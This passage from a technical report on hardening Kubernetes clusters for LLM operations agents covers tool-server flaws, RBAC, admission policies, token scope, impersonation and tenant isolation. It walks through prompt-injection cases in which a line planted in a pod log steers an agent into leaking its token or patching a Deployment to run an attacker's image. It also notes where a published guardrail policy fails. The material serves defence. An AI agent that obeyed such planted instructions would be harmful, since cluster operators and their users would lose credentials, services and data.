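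The advisory reports two tests. The first, run without a cluster, confirmed that the tool server would send a token to an attacker's machine. The second ran the whole attack on a live test cluster with Claude Haiku as the agent, from planting a line in a pod log to stealing the token. The second test shows that the attack works, but the advisory gives no success rate, and a more resistant model might ignore the planted line more often.

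A network rule that let the tool server connect only to the real API server would have prevented the theft, but a strict pod profile would not have. Blocking only internet access might not be enough, because this attacker can deploy pods and could receive the token inside the cluster. A short-lived token would limit how long the attacker could use it. Red Hat's setup guide for its own server uses a token that expires after two hours.

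Version 3.7.0 fixed the general-purpose tool, but in July OSV's *CVE-2026-61459* (2026) disclosed a way around the server's check for dangerous options. In the tools for getting, describing and deleting objects, an attacker could fill the separate fields for an object's type and name with text that kubectl read as an option. The attacker could again redirect the request and collect the token, as the summary in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mcp-Server-Kubernetes package* confirms. Version 3.9.0 fixed this flaw.

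The published severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matter most. The June and July flaws both let an attacker obtain the operator's token, but the June flaw scored 6.1 out of 10 and the July flaw 9.3, on different versions of the scale.

### What a read-only credential would have changed

A read-only switch is a check in the tool server's code, so a bug in that code can disable it. A read-only credential is a token whose RBAC role permits only reads, and the API server enforces that role whatever the tool server sends. The table compares the two for three of the flaws, assuming the token is the only credential the tool server can reach.

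| Flaw | Full-access token, read-only switch on | Read-only token |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion chained to a harmless command (feiskyer's server) | The deletion succeeds | The API server refuses the deletion, but the attacker can still run other programs where the tool server runs |
| Direct call to a hidden delete tool (Flux159's server) | The deletion succeeds | The API server refuses the deletion |
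| Redirected request through the "get" tool (Flux159's server) | The attacker gets a full-access token | The attacker gets a token that can only read |

In the last row, the switch can work as designed and still not help. If an administrator had allowed only the "get" tool, an attacker could still have used it to leak the token. Once the token has left the server, limits on the agent's tools do not restrict how it can be used.

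Even with a read-only token, an attacker can read passwords if the token's role covers Secrets, perhaps including a credential with more permissions. A kubeconfig also often holds several credentials, so an agent with an engineer's usual file might have access to an administrator's token as well as the read-only one. Red Hat's guide avoids this by creating a new ServiceAccount, giving it a read-only role for the cluster or one namespace, and writing its token to a separate kubeconfig.

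A switch that restricts the tool server is still worth turning on, because it can stop an accidental mistake by the model and takes almost no effort. But an administrator should choose the agent's credential as if the switch were off. An agent that repairs faults needs some write permission, so its role has to be narrow in other ways.

### Read-only modes in current servers

Developers of newer servers differ in how much they rely on a read-only switch. By default, Red Hat's server lets an agent do anything in the cluster that the server's credentials allow. Red Hat recommends a dedicated ServiceAccount and treats the `--read-only` option as an extra safeguard for when RBAC permissions are not already restrictive.

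AKS-MCP starts in read-only mode, but its documentation describes the access level as a guardrail against accidents and "not a security boundary". The documentation also lists one of the server's older, specialised diagnostic tools as read-only and available at every access level, even though the tool can run commands inside containers and copy files to and from them. A role without permission to run commands in pods would block that part of the tool.

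The developers of AKS-MCP now support it only as a local program for one trusted user. Microsoft's *Connect your Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) cluster to AI agents* describes an older remote mode, meant for production, in which several people could share a server inside the cluster. The developers have since removed that mode and warn against exposing the server through a proxy or gateway. They therefore don't support using AKS-MCP for an operations agent that runs as a shared service.

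Amazon and Google run tool servers as cloud services, which lets them check the caller's identity outside the agent's environment. AWS's managed server, still in preview, requires one permission for read-only tools and another for tools that can make changes. The ready-made policy *AmazonEKSMCPReadOnlyAccess* grants only the first. The proxy program on the user's machine also has a `--read-only` option, but an attacker with only this policy who removed that option would still lack the second permission. These permissions govern only calls through the tool service. If the same AWS role can change the cluster by another route, an attacker with its credentials can use that route instead.

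Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* lists three addresses for Google's service: one with both reading and writing tools, one with only reading tools, and one for deleting clusters and groups of nodes. The address is a setting in the client, so an attacker with the agent's credentials could try another. The caller's role is a stronger limit. Google Cloud's *Use the GKE remote MCP server* includes a read-only viewer role in the minimum access it specifies, and a caller with no broader role should be unable to make changes through any of the three addresses.

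AWS also publishes an open-source server that people run themselves. It starts in read-only mode. AWS Labs' *awslabs.eks-mcp-server* documents one option that turns on writing and another that gives access to logs and events. Separating these is sensible because logs can contain private data and planted instructions. But both options are settings in the server, so access still has to be limited through the credential's permissions.

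### Typed tools and general command tools

A general command tool accepts almost any kubectl command, while a typed tool does one job and takes a fixed set of arguments, such as a namespace, a pod name and a number of log lines. AKS-MCP offers a general tool by default and keeps its specialised ones for compatibility. The general tool is more flexible, and one tool description takes up less of the model's context than seven.

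With a typed tool, the developer decides which options reach kubectl, so the agent has no parameter for changing the API server's address. The tool server can also check each value against a narrow rule. A port must be a number, and Kubernetes requires most object names to start with a letter or digit. If Flux159's server had enforced the naming rules and accepted only known object types, the July attack would have failed.

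Separate fields still need such checks. Tenable's *CVE-2026-39884* describes another flaw in Flux159's server, in a tool for forwarding network connections to a pod. The tool had fields for the namespace, the object and the ports, but the server joined them into one string and then split it at every space. A space inside a field therefore let an attacker add kubectl options, which could expose internal services to the network. Calling the API directly, as Red Hat's server does, avoids this kind of flaw because there is no command line to add options to.

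Even a perfectly written typed tool can do harm with valid arguments, such as a request to scale `storefront` to zero.

Typed tools also make some diagnoses harder, because their developers have to anticipate what the agent will need. When a payment service keeps running out of memory and restarting, the useful log lines are often from the container that just crashed. kubectl has an option to fetch them, but if the typed log tool lacks it, the agent sees only the new container's normal startup logs. A small set of read-only typed tools also can't run a command inside a pod to test whether it can reach its database, or start a temporary debugging pod with network tools, as an engineer might.

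Developers can recover some of this work by writing tools for specific tasks. AKS-MCP has a typed tool for collecting logs from a cluster's nodes, which would otherwise require a privileged pod or a login to the node. The agent chooses one of four kinds of log and can filter by time, severity or keyword, with a limit of 2,000 lines. A similar tool could test a connection from one named pod to one named service without letting the agent run arbitrary commands. Unfamiliar faults are the hardest to cover this way because nobody has written tools for them yet. An agent without a general command tool would have to hand those faults to an engineer.

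## Limiting the agent at the API server

The flaws in Kubernetes tool servers show that an attacker may bypass a tool server's restrictions or steal its token. After that, only the API server can refuse a request. It can do so through RBAC, which authorizes requests without checking the content of a change, or through admission control, which can inspect that content.

Suppose the agent's only job in the hypothetical cluster is to restart Deployments in the `payments` namespace, for example when the checkout service stops responding. Its requests use the `restarter` ServiceAccount in the `ops-agent` namespace. The API server treats these requests the same whether the agent or a tool server holds the token.

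### A restart is an edit

Kubernetes has no restart operation for a Deployment. The command `kubectl rollout restart` writes the current time into an annotation on the pod template, and the Deployment's controller replaces the pods because the template has changed. StatefulSets, which run databases and other programs that keep state, behave similarly. Palark's *Kubernetes 1.37* mentions that they need a changed template or the same command. The restart request looks like this:

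```json
{"spec": {"template": {"metadata": {"annotations":
  {"kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt": "2026-12-05T09:30:00Z"}}}}}
```

A compromised agent could send this one instead:

```json
{"spec": {"template": {"spec": {
  "serviceAccountName": "release-bot",
  "containers": [{"name": "checkout",
                  "image": "registry.example/attacker:1"}]}}}}
```

It swaps the checkout program for the attacker's and runs it as `release-bot`, the account of the payments team's release pipeline.

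RBAC cannot distinguish the restart from the takeover. Kubernetes' *Authorization* documentation lists everything the API server considers at this stage, including the user, the verb, the kind of object, its namespace and its name. For both requests these are `restarter`, `patch`, `deployments`, `payments` and `checkout`. The request body is not on the list, so a role that allows the restart also allows the takeover. Restricting the role to Deployments with particular names is worth doing, but RBAC cannot limit which fields of those Deployments the role can patch.

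There are good reasons to keep the request body out of the authorization check. Käldström (2025) explains in *KEP-5681*, a proposal to change this part of Kubernetes, that decoding a body for a caller who has no rights would waste the API server's memory and give attackers a way to overload it. Admission controllers may also rewrite the object several times before it reaches storage, so an early check could approve something different from what Kubernetes saves.

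RBAC alone can allow a cruder kind of restart. A role that permits only `create` on `pods/eviction` lets the agent ask Kubernetes to remove pods. Their controller replaces them from the unchanged template, so the agent can't introduce new code. But because replacement pods get new names, the administrator can't restrict the role to one Deployment. An attacker could evict every pod in `payments` at once unless the team has set disruption budgets, which limit how many of a service's pods evictions can take down. Pods without a controller would not be replaced. For services with several replicas and a disruption budget, eviction is probably the better choice because there is no extra policy to get wrong.

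### Why editing a workload means running as its neighbours

The takeover works because of how Kubernetes turns a template into a pod:

1. The template sets the image and the command, so whoever edits it chooses the code.
2. The template also names a ServiceAccount. RBAC has no permission for using a ServiceAccount in a pod, so the API server accepts any account in the pod's namespace.
3. A controller creates the pod under the controller's own identity. At no point does the API server compare the editor's permissions with those of the named account.
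4. Kubernetes mounts a token for that account in the new pod, where the attacker's code can read it.

An attacker who can patch one Deployment can therefore gain at least the combined permissions of every ServiceAccount in its namespace, and those permissions can extend well beyond the namespace. If `release-bot` is also allowed to change Deployments in `storefront`, the attacker can repeat the four steps there with that namespace's accounts. In a namespace such as `kube-system`, where cluster-wide controllers run, permission to patch a Deployment gives the attacker close to full control of the cluster.

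The new pod can load the namespace's Secrets and configuration files and mount volumes that belong to other programs, as Kubernetes' documentation warns. The Restricted pod profile doesn't prevent this, because it permits these kinds of volume, which ordinary applications need.

Powerful ServiceAccounts should therefore not be in a namespace where an agent can edit workloads. Moving `release-bot` to its own namespace would limit the attacker to the API permissions of the checkout service and its neighbours, which for most applications allow very little.

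### Other permissions that lead to more

Kubernetes' security documentation warns about other permissions that grant more access than they seem to, including several that look harmless in a role file.

| Permission | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Read Secrets | The values, which may include a long-lived token for a stronger ServiceAccount |
| `create` on `pods/exec` | Commands inside a running pod, with that pod's token, files and network access |
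| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | A new token for any ServiceAccount that the role covers |
| `bind` on roles | The ability to assign a role whose permissions the attacker lacks |
| `escalate` on roles | The ability to write new permissions into a role without holding them |
| `impersonate` on users, groups or ServiceAccounts | Requests that the API server treats as someone else's |
| Access to `nodes/proxy` | The kubelet's own API, which can run commands in every pod on the node |
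| `patch` on namespaces | The label that sets the pod security profile, and labels that network rules may rely on |
| `create` on PersistentVolumes | A volume that points at a directory on the node |
| Approve certificate requests | A client certificate that logs in under another name |
| Edit admission webhooks | A copy of objects that people submit, and sometimes the power to alter them |

RBAC normally prevents anyone from creating a role or binding that grants permissions they don't have themselves. The `bind` and `escalate` verbs are exceptions to this safeguard. *Issue #036* of a Kubernetes newsletter (Gusev, 2026) describes `escalate` as the verb that turns the check off. An agent that can write roles but has neither verb can only grant permissions it already has.

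Podala Narasimha leaves Secrets, exec, token creation and all RBAC objects out of an agent's roles, because the agent could use any of them to gain more privileges directly. That should be the default for operations agents, although it prevents them from running commands inside pods, which engineers often do to test a connection.

A "read-only" role can still contain one of these routes. Clients can open a command session over WebSocket, which starts with a GET request, so before Kubernetes 1.35 the API server accepted `get` on `pods/exec` as permission to run commands. Kubernetes now also checks for `create`. The kubelet had a similar weakness, so `get` on `nodes/proxy` was enough to run commands in other teams' pods. An attacker who contacts the kubelet directly also bypasses admission policies and the API server's audit log.

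Many clusters routinely grant the `nodes/proxy` permission. The blog post *Kubernetes 1.36 quietly buried one of the worst RBAC patterns in production* reports that Stream Security found 69 widely used installation packages that request it, including those for Prometheus and the Datadog agent, which collect metrics. Version 1.36 made a finer set of kubelet permissions stable (Kubernetes, 2026), so a monitoring program can now list a node's pods or check the kubelet's health and configuration without `nodes/proxy`. The old permission still works wherever an administrator has left it in a role, and an operations agent that uses a monitoring account with such a role will inherit it.

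### A policy that permits only the restart

Distinguishing the restart from the takeover requires checking the content of the change. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy is an object that holds such checks, written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions that are either true or false. The API server evaluates these checks without calling another program.

The role for `restarter` needs `get` and `patch` on Deployments in `payments` and nothing else. This policy then limits what its patches may contain:

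```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: restart-only
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["deployments"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-restarter
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:ops-agent:restarter'
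  variables:
  - name: newMeta
    expression: dyn(object.metadata)
  - name: oldMeta
    expression: dyn(oldObject.metadata)
  - name: newSpec
    expression: dyn(object.spec)
  - name: oldSpec
    expression: dyn(oldObject.spec)
  - name: newNotes
    expression: dyn(object.spec.template.metadata.?annotations.orValue({}))
  - name: oldNotes
    expression: dyn(oldObject.spec.template.metadata.?annotations.orValue({}))
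  validations:
  # A. same containers, account and volumes
  - expression: object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec
  # B. same replica count and other settings
  - expression: >-
      variables.newSpec.all(k, k == 'template' ||
      variables.newSpec[?k] == variables.oldSpec[?k]) &&
      variables.oldSpec.all(k, k in variables.newSpec)
  # C. same labels and notes on the Deployment
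  - expression: >-
      ['labels', 'annotations', 'finalizers', 'ownerReferences'].all(f,
      variables.newMeta[?f] == variables.oldMeta[?f])
  # D. same labels on the pods
  - expression: >-
      ['labels', 'finalizers'].all(f,
      variables.newSpec.template.metadata[?f] ==
      variables.oldSpec.template.metadata[?f])
  # E. same annotations on the pods, except one
  - expression: >-
      variables.newNotes.all(k, k == 'kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt' ||
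      variables.newNotes[?k] == variables.oldNotes[?k]) &&
      variables.oldNotes.all(k, k in variables.newNotes)
  # F. that one holds a time
  - expression: >-
      variables.newNotes[?'kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt'].orValue('').matches(
      '^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}T[0-9]{2}:[0-9]{2}:[0-9]{2}Z$')
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
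metadata:
  name: restart-only
spec:
  policyName: restart-only
  validationActions: ["Deny", "Audit"]
```

The `matchConstraints` select updates to Deployments. Admission treats the request as an update, although its RBAC verb is `patch`. The match condition limits the policy to `restarter` so that engineers can still release software. `failurePolicy: Fail` makes the API server refuse the request if it can't evaluate an expression. The policy has no effect without the second object, the binding.

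In the expressions, `object` is the Deployment as it would look after the change and `oldObject` is the Deployment as it stands. The function `dyn` lets an expression go through an object's fields by name. A question mark before a field name means that the field may be missing, and two missing fields count as equal. All six expressions have to be true:

- A compares the whole description of the pod. The takeover patch fails here, because it changes the image and the ServiceAccount.
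- B goes through every setting of the Deployment except the template, and then checks that none has disappeared. It refuses a patch that sets the replicas to zero. It does not rely on a list of known settings, so it will also cover any that Kubernetes adds later.
- C protects the Deployment's own labels and annotations, including the annotation in which the attacker in the earlier example hid stolen passwords. It also protects owner references, because Kubernetes deletes an object automatically if its only listed owner doesn't exist.
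- D protects the labels that decide which network traffic and network rules apply to the pods.
- E allows exactly one pod annotation to change.
- F requires a timestamp in that annotation. Annotations can hold long text, so without F the attacker could use the permitted one to pass on stolen data.

Even with F, an attacker can leak a small amount of information. The fourteen digits of a timestamp can encode almost six bytes per restart. Kubernetes also lets a client choose its own name, up to 128 characters long, and records that name in the Deployment's change history. The policy ignores this history because legitimate restarts alter it too. The policy stops the agent from changing what runs in `payments`, but it cannot prevent every leak.

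The attacker can also still restart the service repeatedly. The policy can't impose a waiting period, because a CEL expression can't check the current time or earlier requests, and the attacker writes the timestamp. If the Deployment names its image by a tag such as `latest`, the new pods may run whatever image that tag now points to. An attacker who can replace the image in the registry could then deploy the replacement by restarting the service. Naming images by their digest, a hash of their contents, prevents this.

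Some clusters run mutating admission controllers that rewrite Deployments, for example to add a logging container. Validation happens afterwards, so a rewrite could make the policy reject a legitimate restart. An administrator can test for this by sending both patches as `restarter` in server-side dry runs, which run the API server's checks without saving anything.

Käldström points out that the policy must be active before the role exists and must outlast it, or the agent can make any change while the role exists without the policy. Anyone who can edit the policy can also remove it. Kubernetes has no equivalent of the RBAC safeguard for admission policies, so anyone allowed to create one can block every write in the cluster with a condition that is always false. Agents should therefore have no write access to these policies. Version 1.37 turned on a feature that lets administrators load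 admission policies from files on the control plane, where API requests cannot delete them.

### Why admission can't limit reads

Admission policies check a change before the API server stores it. A `get` or `list` request changes nothing, so an admission policy can't refuse the read or remove a field from the response.

This affects even the restart agent. It needs `get` on Deployments, and teams sometimes put passwords directly in a Deployment's environment variables. `restarter` cannot read such a Deployment without also being able to read the password. To prevent this, the payments team would have to move the password into a Secret, which the role does not cover.

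Fetching logs is also a read, so no admission policy can stop an agent from reading lines that contain customer data. Kubernetes treats exec as a connection, and connections do go through admission, so a policy could allow a fixed diagnostic command in a pod and refuse a shell. If the policy allows a shell, admission can't check the commands that the agent then types into it.

### Testing a published policy

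Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper includes an admission policy for operations agents, called `agent-guardrails`. It is meant to stop agents from deleting Deployments and StatefulSets, scaling them to zero, or changing those in the control plane's namespaces or the agents' own. The paper presents the policy as a backstop that holds even if an attacker bypasses the gateway and calls the API server with a stolen token, but reports no tests of it. The paper's own architecture and the Kubernetes API suggest that the policy would miss some of what it is meant to stop.

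The policy's match condition selects ServiceAccounts in the `agents` namespace, whose usernames begin with `system:serviceaccount:agents:`. In the paper's architecture, the agents have no access to the Kubernetes API. They send requests to tool servers, which run in a separate namespace under their own ServiceAccounts and make the API calls. The condition is false for those accounts, so the API server skips the policy for every change the agents request and would apply it only to identities that have no permission to change anything. In the paper's walkthrough of an attack through a log line, this policy is supposed to block a scale-to-zero request that gets past a misconfigured gateway, but as published it would let the request through. The paper says elsewhere that policies should match both agent and tool identities, so the error is limited to the example, and one more condition would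 fix it.

The policy has no rule about images, ServiceAccounts or commands. The takeover patch from the `checkout` example passes all its checks, because the patch deletes nothing, doesn't change the replica count and targets an ordinary namespace. The paper's design also verifies image signatures at admission, which should reject an image that the attacker built. But the attacker could keep the signed image and change the command it runs or the ServiceAccount it runs under.

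The rule on scaling has a subtler problem. Kubernetes offers two ways to change a replica count. A client can edit the Deployment, or it can send a small separate object called Scale, which is what `kubectl scale` does. The policy covers both and accepts the change if this expression is true:

```
!has(object.spec.replicas) || object.spec.replicas > 0
```

The rule accepts a request with no replica count. That is reasonable for a Deployment, since Kubernetes fills in a default of one. In a Scale object, however, the count is an optional plain integer that is marked in the Kubernetes source to be omitted from the encoded object when empty, and Go, the language of that source, treats zero as empty. A request to scale to zero therefore reaches the policy with no count, and the rule accepts it. Deployments don't have this problem because they store the count as a pointer, and a pointer to zero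 is not empty. This follows from the type definitions, and a server-side dry run of `kubectl scale --replicas=0` would confirm it on a particular cluster.

The safer rule requires the count to be present and above zero:

```
has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0
```

Delete requests carry no new object, so they still need the published rule's exemption. The corrected rule would still accept a cut from 40 replicas to one, which might take down a busy shop almost as effectively. Comparing the new count with the old one, as `restart-only` does, would also catch that cut.

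An agent that can edit autoscalers can also scale a Deployment to zero indirectly. A HorizontalPodAutoscaler adjusts a workload's replica count to demand. Network World's *Kubernetes 1.37 advances workload-aware scheduling and cluster networking* (2026) reports that, since version 1.37, it can by default reduce that count to zero if it uses suitable metrics. The policy wouldn't prevent this because it doesn't cover autoscalers or match the identity of the autoscaler's controller, which would make the change to the Deployment.

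All of these gaps come from listing what an agent may not do, whereas `restart-only` lists what it may do. This is practical for one narrow task but gets harder with each task an administrator adds. An agent that also adjusts memory limits would need a policy that allows that one field to change within a set range.

### How long a stolen token works

RBAC and admission apply the same limits to a token wherever the request comes from. Someone who steals the `restarter` token can only read and restart Deployments in `payments`, but these limits don't control how long the stolen token works.

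The token that Kubernetes automatically mounts in a pod nominally lasts about an hour. By default, however, the API server keeps it valid for up to a year, as long as the pod exists, to avoid breaking older programs that read the token once and never reload it. An administrator can avoid this extension by turning off the automatic token and declaring one in the pod with an explicit lifetime of at least ten minutes. A token requested separately through `serviceaccounts/token` need not belong to a pod, so it can remain valid after the pod it was stolen from is deleted.

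Short token lifetimes take little effort to set up and are worth having, but an attacker can read every Secret in a namespace within seconds, before the token expires. Limiting where a token works may help more. Each ServiceAccount token has an audience, the service that should accept it. If an agent reaches the cluster only through a gateway, its token can have only the gateway as its audience, and the API server will reject it.

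Neither measure limits a token to a particular task. *SIG Auth* (Láznička and Käldström, 2026) describes a proposal, which Kubernetes' authentication and authorization group was reviewing in March 2026, that would let the authentication step attach limits to a request. A token could then be restricted to reading pods in one namespace, for example, even if its ServiceAccount has broader permissions.

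### Acting with the requesting user's authority

So far the agent has acted under its own account, which lets a person with few permissions use the agent's. A developer in `analytics` who isn't allowed to access `payments` could ask the agent to restart the checkout service, and `restarter` has permission to do it. Podala Narasimha recommends that an agent working for someone present that person's authority, and describes two ways to do this.

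With impersonation, the tool server sends its own token and adds a header that names the user. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* documentation, the API server authenticates the tool server, checks that it may impersonate the user, replaces the request's identity with the user's, and applies the user's RBAC permissions. The audit log records both the tool server and the user. The developer's request fails because the developer has no rights in `payments`.

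With token exchange, part of the OAuth standard for delegated access, the gateway swaps the user's token for a weaker one that names both the user and the agent. The tool server then allows only actions that both are permitted to take. It has to determine those actions itself, so a bug like those that defeated the read-only modes could remove the limit.

Both methods stop low-privilege users from exceeding their rights, but neither helps much when the user is an administrator. If an administrator asks the agent why a job in `analytics` keeps failing, the agent holds the administrator's permissions while it reads logs that the `analytics` team wrote. An instruction planted in those logs can then make the agent read every Secret in the cluster, which `restarter` could never have done. Delegation makes this attack worse. It also doesn't settle whose permissions the agent should use when an alert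 triggers it and no user has made a request.

The ordinary `impersonate` permission always lets its holder do everything the impersonated user can, in every namespace. An administrator can restrict it to a list of users, but a compromised agent that sets the impersonation header itself will pick the most privileged user on the list. A component that the attacker doesn't control therefore has to set the header, based on the user's own login.

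Impersonation can also bypass the admission policies. Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025) notes that admission receives the identity of the impersonated user, not the caller. Neither `restart-only` nor `agent-guardrails` would match such a request, because both match on a ServiceAccount's name. Matching on the administrator's name instead would restrict the administrator's own work. Kubernetes allows extra fields on an impersonated identity, so a trusted tool server could add one for the policy to match on.

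### Constrained impersonation and conditional authorization

Two changes to Kubernetes address parts of this. Constrained impersonation, the subject of *KEP-5284*, splits the permission in two. A tool server needs one permission to impersonate a particular user and another for each action that it may take as that user. For the restart agent, these rules would go in a cluster-wide role and in a role in `payments`:

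```yaml
# Cluster-wide: may act as Dana
- apiGroups: ["authentication.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["users"]
  resourceNames: ["dana@example.com"]
  verbs: ["impersonate:user-info"]
# In payments: what it may do as Dana
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["impersonate-on:user-info:get", "impersonate-on:user-info:patch"]
```

A request now succeeds only if Dana has permission for it and the tool server is allowed to make it on Dana's behalf. Even if Dana is an administrator, the agent can't read Secrets or act outside the `payments` namespace. This removes most of the objection to delegating an administrator's authority. The agent can still patch Deployments and do whatever that access makes possible, so the tool server still needs an admission policy that recognises its requests.

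Two details can undo the benefit. If the new check fails, the API server falls back to the old `impersonate` permission, so an administrator has to remove that permission from the tool server's role. The new permissions also combine, so a tool server allowed to act as Dana to patch Deployments and as Lee to read logs can also act as Lee to patch Deployments, if Lee is allowed to patch them.

Constrained impersonation has been in beta and on by default since Kubernetes 1.36. Kubernetes features start in alpha, which administrators must switch on, then move to beta, which is often on by default, and then to stable (Bisi, 2026, *Kubernetes Security*). The proposal aims for stable status in version 1.38, which is scheduled for 16 December (Last Week in Kubernetes Development, 2026, *Week Ending November 29, 2026*).

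Käldström proposes conditional authorization for decisions that depend on a request's content. The authorizer could allow a request on a condition, which the API server would check at admission. In Käldström's example, a rule lets Alice create storage claims only in the class `dev`. When Alice sends such a request, the user, verb and kind of object match the rule, but the storage class is still unknown, so the authorizer returns that part of the rule as the condition. If Eve, who has no permissions, sends the same request, the authorizer refuses it immediately without reading the body.

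The restart agent could then have a single rule that allows `restarter` to patch a Deployment if the patch changes only the restart annotation. Today the administrator grants every patch in RBAC, denies most of them in a policy, and has to name the agent correctly in both places. As `agent-guardrails` shows, the two can easily become inconsistent. Checking the agent's permissions can also mislead, because `kubectl auth can-i` reports that `restarter` may patch Deployments without showing that the policy refuses nearly every patch. Under the proposal, the answer would include the condition.

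This feature is not ready. Käldström's proposal first planned an alpha for Kubernetes 1.36, then moved it to 1.37. In the spring, the newsletter Last Week in Kubernetes Development reported that the first code had been merged, a renaming to prepare for the rest. Kubernetes' list of optional features for 1.37 does not include it. In September, during work on 1.38, the newsletter's *Week Ending September 6, 2026* (2026) featured a change that adds support to the API server itself. The feature could therefore appear in 1.38 at the earliest, as an alpha that administrators would have to enable.

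That first version would not add conditions to existing RBAC roles. The conditions would come from a separate authorization service or a future extension of RBAC. The proposal also covers only requests that pass through admission, and leaves reads for later. For now, an administrator who wants to keep an agent from reading part of a namespace has to move that part to another namespace or keep the agent out of the whole namespace.

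## One agent serving several tenants

How much a compromised agent can read and change also depends on how the administrator separates the teams that share the cluster. Suppose an agent answers incidents for the `payments`, `storefront` and `analytics` teams. The administrator could choose among four arrangements:

- One agent has a ServiceAccount with rights across the whole cluster.
- Each namespace has its own agent instance, with a ServiceAccount that works only there.
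- Each team has a virtual control plane, which looks to the team like a separate cluster but usually runs its pods on shared machines. Each one has its own agent instance.
- Each team has a real cluster and an agent instance of its own.

Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a tenant. Its *Multi-tenancy* documentation describes a spectrum from "hard" multi-tenancy, a term often used for the strong isolation needed by tenants who don't trust each other, to "soft" multi-tenancy, which covers anything weaker. It also distinguishes control plane isolation, which keeps tenants away from each other's API objects, from data plane isolation, which covers nodes, networks and storage. Hard multi-tenancy usually needs extra work on the data plane because attackers have more ways in there. An operations agent starts with API access, so control plane isolation matters at least as much for it.

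### Cluster-wide rights or one agent per namespace

A compromised agent with cluster-wide rights can read and change whatever its role covers in all three namespaces. If the role includes objects that belong to no namespace, one request can affect every team. For example, deleting a custom resource definition (CRD), which adds a new kind of object to the API, also deletes every object of that kind in the cluster. A misconfigured admission webhook, an outside service that the API server calls before it accepts a change, can block all new pods.

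With one agent instance per namespace, the API server refuses the `analytics` agent's requests for `payments` Secrets. This adds almost no overhead, but isolation also depends on several other settings. By default, pods can connect to pods in any namespace, and the cluster's DNS service answers lookups across all of them. An attacker who can send network traffic from the `analytics` agent could therefore find and contact the payments services unless network policies prevent it.

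The agent may also see namespace names that it shouldn't. *A Multi-Tenant Framework for Cloud Container Services* (Zheng, Zhuang and Guo, 2021) notes that the API can't filter a list of namespaces by tenant. An agent with permission to list namespaces therefore sees them all, and some names may identify customers. Mistakes in RBAC are another risk. In KubeFM's *Kubernetes Security for Regulated AI Workloads* (2026), Andrew Martin of the security company ControlPlane says that RBAC bindings are easy to get wrong, and that the company built formal models to check them because static analysis didn't work.

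### How a virtual control plane works

A virtual control plane gives each tenant its own API server, controllers and data store. A separate host cluster manages the machines, and a program called a syncer copies selected objects between the two. Zheng and colleagues built an early open-source version, VirtualCluster. vCluster's *Architecture* describes a current product with a similar design. If an agent edits the checkout Deployment, the change takes this route:

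1. The agent sends the edit to the payments team's API server, which applies that team's RBAC and admission policies.
2. A controller in the same control plane creates a pod object from the new template.
3. The syncer copies the pod into a namespace on the host cluster.
4. The host cluster's scheduler normally chooses a node, and the kubelet there starts the containers.
5. The syncer copies the pod's status back, and the agent sees it running.

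The Deployment itself stays in the tenant's control plane. By default, vCluster copies pods, Secrets, ConfigMaps, Services and PersistentVolumeClaims to the host. *Sync to host from virtual* lists network policies, ServiceAccounts, persistent volumes and custom resources among the objects vCluster does not copy by default.

A compromised `analytics` agent can't read a `payments` Secret in this arrangement because the `analytics` API server has never stored one. This separation is stronger than an RBAC rule, which an administrator can misconfigure. Even with full administrator rights, the agent can delete CRDs or break webhooks only for its own team.

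The proxies between tenant and host still have to separate tenants correctly. vCluster's *Shared-node security hardening* notes that before version 0.34, a proxy to the kubelet did not restrict pod lists and container logs to the tenant's own pods.

The `restart-only` admission policy from the previous section belongs in the tenant's API server, because the host cluster never receives the Deployment. A rule against privileged pods should also exist on the host, where an agent with administrator rights in the tenant's control plane can't remove it. vCluster enforces no pod security profile unless an administrator sets one.

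The measured overhead depends on the test. Zheng and colleagues took about 23 seconds to create 10,000 pods for 100 tenants, compared with 18 seconds when they sent the requests straight to the host cluster. Throughput fell by about 21% in most tests and 34% at worst, and the syncer used roughly six processors and 1.2 GB of memory at its peak. Under normal load, the syncer added one or two milliseconds. The nodes were simulated, so these times leave out downloading images and starting containers.

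*Multitenant Containers as a Service (CaaS) for Clouds and Edge Clouds* (2023) found a larger gap with 32 tenants. VirtualCluster took 134 seconds to create 10,000 pod objects on the host, while EdgeNet, in which tenants share one control plane, took 27. Both tests are several years old and involve mass pod creation. Either delay would hardly affect an agent that restarts a few pods. The lasting burden is running a control plane for every tenant, which is modest for three teams but, as Zheng and colleagues warn, could rule the design out for thousands.

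### What the tenants still share

| Component | Namespaces in one cluster | Virtual control planes on shared nodes | Dedicated clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| API server and its data store | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| CRDs and admission webhooks | Shared | Separate, though the host's webhooks can affect every tenant's pods | Separate |
| DNS | Shared | Separate in vCluster | Separate |
| Nodes, their kernels and kubelets | Shared | Shared | Separate |
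| Central store of logs and metrics | Shared if the teams use one | Shared if the teams use one | Shared if the teams use one |
| Agent's memory and model context | Shared if the teams use one agent | Shared if the teams use one agent | Shared if the teams use one agent |

Shared nodes are the main weakness of virtual control planes. Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-tenancy security* warns that an attacker who takes over a node can read every Secret and volume mounted there. The attacker may also be able to use the kubelet to move to other nodes. A later section covers sandboxes that make such a takeover harder. According to vCluster, shared nodes "aren't a security boundary" for untrusted tenants who can run their own workloads. It recommends giving each of those tenants private nodes, which brings the arrangement close to a dedicated cluster.

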